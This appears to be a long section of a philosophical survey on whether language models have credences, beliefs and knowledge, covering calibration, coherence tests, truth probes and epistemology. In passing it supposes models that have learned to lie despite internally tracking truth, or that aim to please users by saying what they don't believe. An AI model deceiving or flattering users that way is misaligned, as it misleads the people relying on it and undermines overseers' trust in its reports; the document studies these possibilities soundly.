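*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decisions. The researchers ask the model for the probability that a condition is present and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then as it rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the condition is present. The decision should also give no information about whether the condition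 is present beyond what the stated probability gives.

Suppose a model states a 40% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and orders treatment for half of them. If 30 of the 50 treated patients have the disease but only 10 of the other 50 do, the model's decisions reflect information that the stated 40% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues prove that no agent in a broad class of nearly rational decision-makers could make such decisions if the stated probability were its belief. On diagnostic tasks in four medical settings, the models' decisions did reflect such extra information, but the discrepancy between decisions and stated probabilities was relatively small in the strongest models.

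Both studies provide the evidence from choices that a behaviourist needs, so there is now a fairly good behaviourist case that the strongest models have credences.

### Do the figures obey the rules of probability?

Many philosophers hold that credences should satisfy the axioms of probability, a view known as probabilism. Hofweber and colleagues apply an argument for it by the philosopher James Joyce (1998) to models trained to be truthful. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film and 0.4 that he did not. Its total squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 if he did and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 if he did not. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have errors of 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce proved that credences that violate the axioms always have an alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is.

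The argument is about what credences should be like, so a model could have incoherent credences, just as people do when they rate a detailed story as more probable than part of it. Hofweber and colleagues add that pretraining teaches a model to reproduce text that contradicts itself, so incoherent answers may show that it learned its training data well. Still, if a model's figures were wildly incoherent, we would have little reason to think that they all measured one state.

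Recent tests give mixed results, which depend on both the rule and the measure:

- *Negation.* A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average violation of 0.293 for the first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, but only 0.122 for its stated ones.
- *Conjunction.* Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) found violations in 0–10% of cases for five recent commercial models.
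- *Monotonicity.* The same benchmark checked whether probabilities kept moving in the right direction as a relevant quantity increased. The five models reversed direction in 28–33% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6, which never broke the conjunction rule, did so in 29%.
- *Total probability.* If a model gives 80% to a film being from the 1990s, 60% to Fincher having directed it if so, and 10% if not, it should give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50% to Fincher having directed it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence on this rule varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models, and that persistent incoherence was a sign of error.

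The negation result is a problem for bridge principles. Both figures came from the same network, and first-token probabilities did worse, so at least some of the incoherence must come from how the researchers read the network. The contrast between conjunction and monotonicity suggests that models may do better on famous fallacies than on less familiar consequences of the same theory.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2026) looked for coherence in models' activations. They trained probes on 12 post-trained models to sort statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into true, false and neither, where the "neither" statements contained invented names. They applied other probes to conditional statements of the form "Given $x$, $P$". They then checked whether the probabilities for $P$, for $x$ and for the conditional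 could come from a single coherent distribution.

At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent in any model and subject. But the median distance from the nearest coherent set of probabilities was small, at 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. These distances are root-mean-square averages over nine probabilities, so at a distance of 0.062 a single probability could be off by as much as 15 percentage points. Yamin and colleagues also worry about probes in general, because researchers train them on labels that contain information from outside the model. Dies and colleagues describe their figures as estimates of support, not direct observations of a latent credence.

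Their main measure, graded stability, tests a belief against each statement the model does not reject. It is the share of those statements that, when taken as given, leave the belief's probability above a threshold. Two claims can have equal support on their own and still differ in stability. For instance, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which could make its belief about Oslo less stable.

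To see whether this affects behaviour, the researchers compared beliefs with equal probability and challenged the model about each one three times, as a disagreeing user might. On average, the less stable belief changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. We expect a strong belief to be harder to change, so this is modest evidence that something in the activations plays part of a belief's role, and that one number per proposition doesn't fully capture it.

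### Response to evidence

A credence should also change when evidence comes in. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two older OpenAI models questions with and without accompanying passages of text, and compared the models' average stated confidence. The table shows the results for science questions.

| Text supplied | GPT-3.5, confidence | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
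|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Passage supporting the right answer | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting passage | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting passage with conflicting sentences added | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Passage about another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Supporting evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should. Conflicting evidence lowered it significantly only in GPT-4o. Irrelevant text, which should have made no difference, also lowered it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow the rules of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that beliefs come in degrees and should change with evidence as probability theory requires.

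The failure with conflicting evidence is less clear than it looks. The theory concerns confidence in one fixed hypothesis, but the study recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave. Suppose a rational reader is 85% sure that animal cells use mitochondria to convert food into energy. She then reads a convincing passage that names chloroplasts, and becomes 83% sure of chloroplasts. Her confidence in mitochondria has fallen to 17% at most, but the study's measure would record a drop of only two points. On school maths problems, conflicting solutions reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3% and raised its confidence from 74% to 93%, most likely because it adopted the wrong solutions it had read.

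The effect of irrelevant text is harder to explain away, because accuracy fell too. But when Kim and colleagues used text from a completely different field, the results were closer to those with no text. The models may have treated any passage on a related topic as relevant.

Other tests keep the hypotheses fixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models updated their credences more consistently with the theorem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models had to revise probabilities as experimental results came in, and their answers departed substantially from an exact Bayesian calculation after only a few experiments. Letting them reason first greatly reduced the gap. The models set up Bayes' theorem correctly, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

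*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a subtler failure, which Falck and colleagues reported in 2024. A Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences they might have after the next observation, weighted by their probability. If the observation has a 60% chance of raising their credence to 0.9 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.4, their credence now should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Models violated this condition in controlled experiments with artificial data.

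Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for revising beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. But people learn most of what they know about film directors from other people's words, and a passage in a prompt seems to be much the same kind of evidence. If so, these tests are fair, and they show that models respond to evidence in roughly the right direction but not reliably by the right amount.

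### A credence, or a belief about a probability?

Being 75% sure that a film won an award seems different from believing that the probability it won is 75%. The first is a degree of belief in a claim about the film, while the second is an ordinary belief about a probability. A model that writes "75%" might be expressing either.

Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a proposition. The best-known objection involves Amy, who is waiting for a package. A mathematician tells her that it has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Amy can't work out whether the proposition is true, so she might reasonably be about 50% confident that the package has arrived. But she knows that her evidence settles the matter and that the evidential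 probability is therefore either 0 or 1, so she doesn't believe that it is 50%.

Lennertz replies that a thought about probability need not be a belief. Amy can accept that the probability is 50%, which means relying on it when she decides what to do, without being committed to its truth.

If Lennertz is right, a model's "75%" could report both a credence and a thought about probability. The more common view is that the two are distinct, and the difference then matters most for models that reason before they answer. A model can work through Bayes' theorem and write down the result as it would for any other sum. To find out whether it also has a credence of 0.75, we have to see what it does next. If it declines to pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the claim is true, the calculation hasn't guided its choice. Smolin and Wilder found mismatches of this kind between stated probabilities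 and bets, but far fewer in the most capable models.

Acceptance, as Lennertz describes it, also guides action, so a model that bet in line with its confidence figure would fit his account too. A model's choices can therefore show that the figure guides it, but not whether its attitude is a degree of belief or acceptance.

### The missing mechanism

Keeling and Street thought that answer frequencies might indicate credences, given the right temperature and sampling method. But they found no account of how information about a model's credence would reliably get into those frequencies. The causal findings of 2026 provide something similar for stated confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, a state that the network computes while reading an answer helps determine the confidence it later writes.

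But this mechanism doesn't guarantee that the report is faithful, since other circuits can raise the written figure whether or not the answer is right. Researchers also haven't shown that the state that shapes the report guides the model's decisions. The closest thing to a mechanism for answer frequencies is still the conjecture by Nakkiran and colleagues about how pretraining calibrates base models, but post-training disrupts that calibration.

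The mentalist claim is therefore better supported than it was in 2024, but still unproven. To prove it, researchers would have to change one internal state and show that the model's stated probability, its bets and its response to new evidence all change together in the way a single credence would require.

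## Whether a model has beliefs at all

Philosophers have different accounts of what belief is, so they would disagree about whether a model's internal state was a degree of belief even if that one state controlled the model's stated probability, its bets and its response to evidence. Depending on their account, they also give very different weight to confidence that is high on right answers and low on wrong ones.

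### What belief requires

Representationalists hold that someone who believes Fincher directed *Fight Club* has an internal state that represents him as the film's director and guides what they think and do. On a dispositional account, the belief is a tendency to behave as if Fincher directed the film, for instance by naming him when asked. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and having beliefs and desires is the best explanation of that behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, what goes on inside the system doesn't directly matter to an interpretationist.

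For a representationalist, well-placed confidence is indirect evidence of belief. If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, something in the network must carry information that separates them. The confidence scores alone don't show what the state carrying this information represents or whether the network uses it for anything else.

For a dispositionalist, a belief is made up of many tendencies, and reporting a high probability is only one of them. Someone who names Tarantino as a film's director, bets on it and draws conclusions about his career from it believes that he directed the film, even if he didn't. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden number predicts both a model's probability reports and its decisions is therefore better evidence of belief than a low calibration error, because it links the reports to another of those tendencies.

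An interpretationist has to attribute a goal to the model as well as a level of confidence, because beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination. Suppose a test deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. If a model answers when its confidence is 84% and declines when it is 63%, we can explain both choices by saying that it wants a high score and is surer in the first case. This explanation would fail if the model's confidence were unrelated to its choices, but it doesn't require the confidence to be calibrated, since an overconfident person is no harder to interpret than a modest one.

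The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue more directly that models have beliefs, because models answer questions and answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Millière and Buckner describe this as a particularly strong version of a view close to interpretationism. If this argument works, a model doesn't need well-placed confidence to have beliefs, because a model that got everything wrong would still be answering. But a sceptic can reply that a model only produces text that we use as an answer, and that producing such text doesn't presuppose any beliefs.

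### Four standards for an internal belief

A representationalist needs to know what to look for inside the network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a researcher reads from the network should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. If the model has credences, they should do well on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards well-placed confidence. We require accuracy because we attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and a state that could represent truth badly without making the model perform any worse would not explain the model's success.

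Accuracy isn't enough to show that a model's internal state is a belief, because researchers can only test accuracy on settled questions. On those questions, true statements also tend to be easy to verify online and widely accepted by scientists. A state that tracked wide acceptance could therefore pass the test but be wrong on disputed questions, where we would most like to know what the model believes.

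Coherence requires the beliefs to be roughly consistent and to stay the same when the wording changes. A method that reads a model's beliefs about single statements should also work on combinations of them, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. But coherence alone is not enough, since a state that tracked what is true in some fictional world would also be coherent.

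Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects. If the pattern that stood for "true" in geography stood for "false" in medicine, a researcher would need to know the medical answers before she could read the model's medical beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this standard for practical reasons. A network that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Failing the uniformity standard is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use standard.

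Use requires the network to rely on the state as it would on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user going out in the rain asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model recommends the newspaper after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, that is evidence of use. Use is generally hard to test because a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. For example, an honest speaker and a liar can share a belief and say opposite things because of it.

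*Representation Without Control* (2026) shows why researchers need to test whether a signal inside a model affects its behaviour. A Gemma model's activations contained a signal for whether a gain or loss had been realised, and the signal carried over to prompts the researchers had not used to find it. But steering the model along the signal's direction did not reliably change how much risk it took. Steering it the opposite way did not reverse its choices either, which makes it less likely that the steering was too weak.

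### What truth probes have found

The first well-known attempts to read beliefs from activations each relied on one standard. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on activations for statements labelled true or false. Their standard was accuracy, and their probes were very accurate on their own sets of statements.

Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels and used a form of coherence instead. They trained a probe on pairs of opposite statements to keep this quantity low:

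$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

Here $p^+$ is the probe's output for a statement and $p^-$ its output for the opposite statement. The first term is zero if the two add up to 1. The second penalizes outputs of 0.5 for both. The total is zero whether the outputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so a probe for falsehood can score as well as a probe for truth. So can a probe for any other property that exactly one of two opposite statements has, such as being what most people in some country believe.

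In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) tested both methods and found that they failed in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, this kind of probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if it had trained on some other negated sentences. A probe that classified 80% of the original statements correctly but ignored the word "not" would classify only 20% of their negations correctly, and so half of an even mixture. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

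This result counts against the probes but doesn't show that the models had no beliefs. Later methods have worked better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that sorted unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The paper concludes that the model works out whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers, and that later layers can still produce a false output, for instance because the model has learned to lie.

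That conclusion goes further than the accuracy figure supports. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already argued that a probe can disagree with a model's output without the model lying. Researchers fit the probe to the right answers, so it may combine pieces of information that the network never combines. The probe would then be more accurate than the output even though the network had not reached a different answer internally.

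Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a network's layers, and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Their results differ by standard:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong sensitivity to truth in large models |
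| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Consistent truth directions across subjects when the probe trains on varied data |
| Use | Steering along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for single heads, hence the title. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a fairly simple role.

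This is the best evidence so far that one kind of state can partly meet all four standards, but two of the results need careful interpretation. A probe trained on many subjects looks for a direction that works in all of them, so a harder test of uniformity is whether that direction also works in a subject missing from the training data. And a change in behaviour is evidence of use only if it is the change that a different belief would cause. Steering that made a model call true statements false would be some evidence of this, but steering that made it plan badly for the rain would be much better evidence.

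*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives a more specific example of models using an internal signal. Models took back a wrong answer only when the signal marked it as incorrect. Steering the signal changed whether they took the answer back and made them more likely to check it further, as we would expect from someone who had come to doubt it. But the signal often disagreed with what the same model said when asked about the fact directly. A model could therefore treat a claim as true in one context and reject it in another, which is a failure of coherence.

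### Does a text predictor aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues set out an argument that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but point out that not every representation is a belief. A person who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, which philosophers express by saying that belief aims at truth.

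The next step in the argument is that a model's internal states should be judged by what training shapes them to do, which in pretraining is to predict text. Suppose nearly every text about some historical figure repeats the same myth. A base model will predict those texts better if it represents the myth as true, and by the standard of its training this is not an error. On this argument, truth matters only where it helps with prediction, so none of the model's states aims at truth and none of them is a belief.

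I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because a similar one would apply to people. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, and it will favour a false belief over a true one if the false one leads to more offspring. Herrmann and Levinstein use this comparison against a simpler argument, that models can't track truth because they are only trained to predict text, but it also applies here. A process with one overall objective can shape a particular state to do something more specific. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the philosopher Karen Neander, toads have perceptual states whose function is to respond to small, dark, moving objects, because toads with such states caught more flies. Pretraining might likewise preserve a state because it tracks who directed which film, which helps to predict text. That state would fail at its function if it represented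 the wrong director.

Hofweber and colleagues accept the argument for base models but hold that further training can supply the missing aim. If developers reward truthful replies, they select internal states because those states contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what the states are for. Connecting the model to a camera could do the same by making the states respond to what is in front of the camera. Pretraining could also do it if developers chose the text because it was true. Text that was true by luck would not be enough, since the question is what the states are supposed to do.

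They also raise two doubts about this reply. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always true, and a camera only shows how things look. The first doubt is more serious, because a rater who prefers a confident falsehood will train the model to produce one. The second applies equally to human eyes, so it can't be a reason to treat models differently.

Reinforcement learning with an answer key avoids part of this problem. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the key and penalised the squared error of its stated confidence. The training therefore scored the stated confidence against whether the answer was right, rather than a rater's approval. It scored the internal state that produced that confidence only indirectly.

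If Hofweber and colleagues are right, base models have no beliefs, but post-trained models might. Post-training often disrupts calibration, however, so base models tend to have the better calibrated output probabilities. The results of Kadavath and colleagues, who mostly used base models, would then show that models carry information about which answers are true without believing any of them.

### Goals, actions and unstable answers

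Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models have internal representations. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation: a state should carry information, affect behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Its training had left out a quarter of the possible games, and the network played equally well in those, so it had not just memorised games.

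Millière and Buckner add that when researchers flipped a square in the network's internal board, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. But later work suggests that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent procedure. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, since every square has a definite state and the network needs those states to find a legal move.

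Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models act in a way that calls for beliefs and desires. To support the view that they do, they argue that producing text is a rich enough form of action, because we would not deny beliefs to a person who could only act by writing. Software agents built on language models also break a programming task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve.

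Against this, they point out that users set an agent's goals, that agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and that training gives them a mix of tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first two points have little bearing on belief. An employee carrying out someone else's plan has beliefs about how it is going, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs.

A related worry, based on work by the philosopher Grace Helton, is that a believer must be able to change its mind, but a model's weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model still learns from what it reads in a conversation. On this view, the changeable beliefs are in the activations, and the weights contain something more like fixed tendencies to form them.

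The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues argued in 2023 that small changes in a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models, and they suggest two replies.

One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. But researchers measure calibration over thousands of separate conversations. If each conversation had its own believer, those believers would be well calibrated as a group only because they shared the same weights, so we would do better to look in the network for the state that explains the calibration. The other reply is that a model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This is possible, but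 we would need independent evidence of what the model believes. Otherwise we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

How unstable models are is partly an empirical question, and the answer is changing. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that instability is a weaker objection to attributing beliefs to the most capable models than it was in 2023, at least when the evidence is in the prompt.

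### The imitation objection

A model's reports might not be about the model, even if they are stable and well calibrated. Some researchers who train models to state their confidence have raised this worry.

- Premise 1: Training teaches a model to write as people write, including what they write about how sure they are.
- Premise 2: Some people are well calibrated, and a model that imitated them well would be well calibrated too.
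- Premise 3: A model can imitate a confident or hesitant speaker without having any confidence of its own.
- Conclusion: A model's calibrated reports are no evidence of its own states.

The best reply is to deny premise 2. A speaker's confidence matches how often that speaker is wrong on each kind of question, and the model makes different errors. Suppose a film historian is right about 90% of questions on silent films and 60% of questions on recent ones, and states those figures as her confidence. A model that has learned to talk like her states the same figures, but is right about 60% of the time on silent films and 90% on recent ones. Over 100 questions of each kind, the historian has an ECE of 0, while the model has an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing. To be calibrated, the model would need information about its own errors, which it can't get by copying her.

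Imitation therefore explains bad calibration better than good calibration. Xiong and colleagues recorded high, round figures, which we would expect from a model that had learned how people talk about confidence but not how often its own answers were right.

But the reply works only to the extent that the model's errors differ from the speaker's. Models learn from human text, so they are likely to make more mistakes where people know little or disagree. Suppose the model in the example correctly answers 85% of the questions on silent films and 55% of those on recent ones. The historian's figures then give it an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.68, even though they use no information about the model. That AUROC is higher than the average for any of the five models Xiong and colleagues tested. A model could therefore get a moderately good score by pure imitation.

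A model can also have information about its own errors without being in a state of confidence. Developers could train a model on its own record until it wrote "60%" after every answer about silent films. The figure would match the model's accuracy rather than any human speaker's, but the model would only be applying a rule about a topic, much as an insurer reads a chance of death from a table. Cacioli's training on a model's own success rates has the same limit, since the model may have learned only which questions are obscure.

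The reply is strongest when a model's confidence matches errors that other speakers and other models don't share, on new questions within the same topic. The network must then contain information about its own chance of answering that question correctly. The model may still have learned from people how to put this information into words, but that is compatible with its having something to report. There is little evidence of such cases, since models predict their own right answers barely better than other models do. The imitation objection therefore remains unanswered for most published results on stated confidence, although it applies less easily to confidence that researchers read from activations or infer from choices.

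### Playing a character

Shanahan's view of chatbots as role-players takes the objection further. When a chatbot writes that it is 95% sure, on his view, the confidence belongs to the character it is playing and not to the network. An actor playing a doctor can likewise announce a diagnosis with complete confidence without believing it.

The comparison fits some cases well. If a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the model may write that it is certain of this, but that doesn't show that the network believes it. The comparison fits less well when the model expresses less confidence on questions the network tends to get wrong. An actor playing a doctor takes their confidence from the script, so it would match their own medical knowledge only by accident. A defender of the role-play view can answer that the model usually plays a helpful assistant who knows only what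 the network knows. But to play that part, the network needs information about the limits of its own knowledge.

Changing the character a model plays should help distinguish the model's own beliefs from its role. For example, a model might argue in character that the Earth is flat. If a state in the network still marked that claim as false, and the model relied on that state as soon as it had to plan a real flight, the state would be a good candidate for the network's own belief. If the state changed with the character, it would represent what is true in the story.

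Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output for a sentence can depend on related sentences that come before it. The model may be responding properly to evidence, as a reader should when they learn something relevant, or the probe may be detecting what is true according to the text. Existing results don't settle which of these happens. To test this, researchers could give a model the same claim once as a reliable report and once as a line in a play, and check whether only the report changes the probe's output and the model's later decisions.

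## Whether knowledge needs well-placed confidence

A model could believe that Fincher directed *Fight Club* without knowing it, since a true belief can be a lucky guess. A well-calibrated model that answers "David Fincher" and writes 95% seems better placed than one that gives the same answer with no sign of how far to trust it. But stated confidence and P(IK) are evidence about whether a model knows that it knows who directed the film, which is different from knowing who directed it. They matter for whether it knows who directed the film only if knowing something requires a grasp of how likely one is to be right, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

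### What turns a true belief into knowledge

On the traditional account, to know something is to have a true belief that is justified, or held for good reasons. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that this isn't enough, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal he sees is a dog, but a real sheep is standing in the field where he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet he doesn't know. A language model would be in a similar position if it got the right answer to a long calculation because two of its mistakes happened to cancel out.

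Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, judge a belief by the track record of the process that produced it. In the simplest version, a true belief is knowledge if that process usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer has any opinion about it. The difficulty is deciding how to define the process. Suppose a model is right on 99% of questions about very famous films, 92% of questions about films and 75% of all trivia questions. The answer "David Fincher" belongs to all three groups, and the theory doesn't specify which rate to use. Grouping answers by confidence, as researchers do to measure calibration, only adds another rate to choose from.

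Defenders of a safety condition on knowledge, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, require that the believer could not easily have been wrong. This has to mean that the same way of answering could not easily have led to a false answer. If the condition concerned only the fact itself, even a lucky guess that Fincher directed the film would meet it, because that fact could hardly have been otherwise. With a language model, researchers can check some of the ways an answer could have gone wrong by drawing another sample or rewording the question. Other checks, such as training the model again on different text, are too expensive to run. A model might name Fincher in every sample because it learned his name from a single web page, even though that page could easily have contained an error and led the model to give a false answer.

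Timothy Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge, rather than the reverse. On his knowledge-first view, knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus something else. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes believing a proposition as being disposed to treat it as if one knew it, mainly by relying on it as a premise when deciding what to do. This suggests looking at what a model does with its answer afterwards, though it gives no checklist for judging the answer itself.

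### The examinee, the clairvoyant and Truetemp

In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, a French-Canadian who insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean thinks he is guessing, but he gives the right year for the death of Elizabeth I, 1603, because he once learned the date, though he has forgotten learning it. Radford concluded that Jean knows the date although he isn't confident of it and doesn't even believe it. David Armstrong replied that Jean does believe it, without realising that he does. On both readings, someone can know something while sincerely denying that they know it.

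Models often behave like Jean. In the test by Park and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about four in five of the trivia questions whose answers it had claimed not to know. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain such a high rate. If Jean knows when Elizabeth died, the model's mistaken denials are failures of self-evaluation, not signs that it lacked the knowledge.

Two other examples seem to point the opposite way. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour held that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view it is an accident that the belief is true. Keith Lehrer (1990) imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device that gives him accurate thoughts about the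 temperature. He thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked. Lehrer held that he doesn't know the temperature either.

A base model that recalls a director's name is rather like Truetemp. Training has given it a disposition to produce right answers, but it need not have any view about how reliable that disposition is. If Lehrer is right that such a disposition isn't enough for knowledge, well-placed confidence could be what the model lacks.

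But suppose the surgeon adds a second device, which makes Truetemp feel sure when the first device is working well and doubtful when it isn't. His confidence is now well placed, but he has no more reason to trust it than he had to trust his thoughts about the temperature. Someone who shares Lehrer's intuition should therefore ask for a reason that the believer can appreciate, as well as an AUROC close to 1. A model with its own test results in the prompt would have such a reason, even if its confidence were no better placed than before.

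Reliabilists can answer that we don't usually require this much for knowledge. A small child knows there is a dog in the room without having any view about whether eyesight is reliable, and Williamson likewise holds that animals without language act on what they know. Norman and Truetemp may seem ignorant only because we have good reason to distrust clairvoyance and thoughts with no apparent source.

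That reply is weaker for language models, because their training text contains many reports that language models invent facts. A person who learns that a fifth of the entries in a reference book are false can't simply keep trusting its entries, even the true ones. If a model has similar evidence about its own answers, it may need a way to tell which ones are likely to be false, and well-placed confidence would provide one. This is probably the best argument for making well-placed confidence a condition of knowledge. But it applies only to believers who have a reason for doubt, so it doesn't show that knowledge always requires such confidence.

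### Knowing that one knows

Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it, even if they have never considered the matter. They call this the KK principle, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its classic defence in 1962. If the principle is true, persistently bad self-evaluation is evidence against knowledge, because a model that can't tell which questions it knows the answers to would know fewer answers than it gets right.

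Williamson argued against the principle in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A man judges by eye the height of a distant tree, which is in fact 666 inches tall, or about 17 metres. The argument assumes the following:

- He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
- He can't distinguish heights one inch apart, and he is aware of this. So for every number $i$, he knows that if the tree is $i+1$ inches tall, he does not know that it isn't $i$ inches tall.
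- He knows whatever he deduces from what he knows.
- Whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it (the KK principle).

He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall and, by the principle, knows that he knows it. He also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it isn't 0 inches tall. He can therefore deduce that it isn't 1 inch tall. He can repeat this reasoning for 2 inches, then 3, and eventually 666. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and no one can know something false. At least one assumption must therefore be wrong, and Williamson rejects the KK principle. Its defenders have to reject another assumption, most plausibly the second one.

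A simple model of the man's eyesight shows why the principle might fail. Suppose his judgement can be off by up to 20 inches, so that he knows a claim about the height only if it would be true of every tree within 20 inches of the real one. He knows that the tree is over 640 inches if it is over 660, which it is. To know that he knows this, he would have to know that it is over 660, and for that it would have to be over 680. For each further level of knowledge, the tree would have to be another 20 inches taller.

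A model could likewise know facts at the edge of its memory without being in a position to know that it does. But this explains poor self-evaluation only near the edge. The man knows that the tree is over 600 inches, and he also knows that he knows it, because that only requires the tree to be over 640 inches. If a model gives a fact correctly in every sample and every wording, it should likewise be able to know that it knows the fact, and even to know that it has this further knowledge. If it still denies knowing the fact, there has to be another explanation, such as a trained habit of caution or, as with Jean, a lost connection between the fact and the judgement about it.

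P(IK) is also an imperfect measure of the second level. It predicts how often a model will answer correctly, and a model can answer correctly without knowledge. A model can also learn to make this prediction without privileged access to its own states.

### Four kinds of answer

The table applies the accounts to four answers a model might give or fail to give. The column for justified true belief leaves aside Gettier's problem.

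| Answer | Justified true belief | Reliabilism | Safety | Knowledge-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, at 60% confidence | If the model believes it and has good reasons | If the process is right often enough | If other samples and wordings would be right too | Only if the model relies on it outright |
| Right, but only once in ten samples | No | No | No | No |
| Confident error | No | No | No | No |
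| Right answer ranked first internally but never given | Only if the ranking amounts to a justified belief | Only if it amounts to a belief | Only if it amounts to a belief | Not unless the model relies on it |

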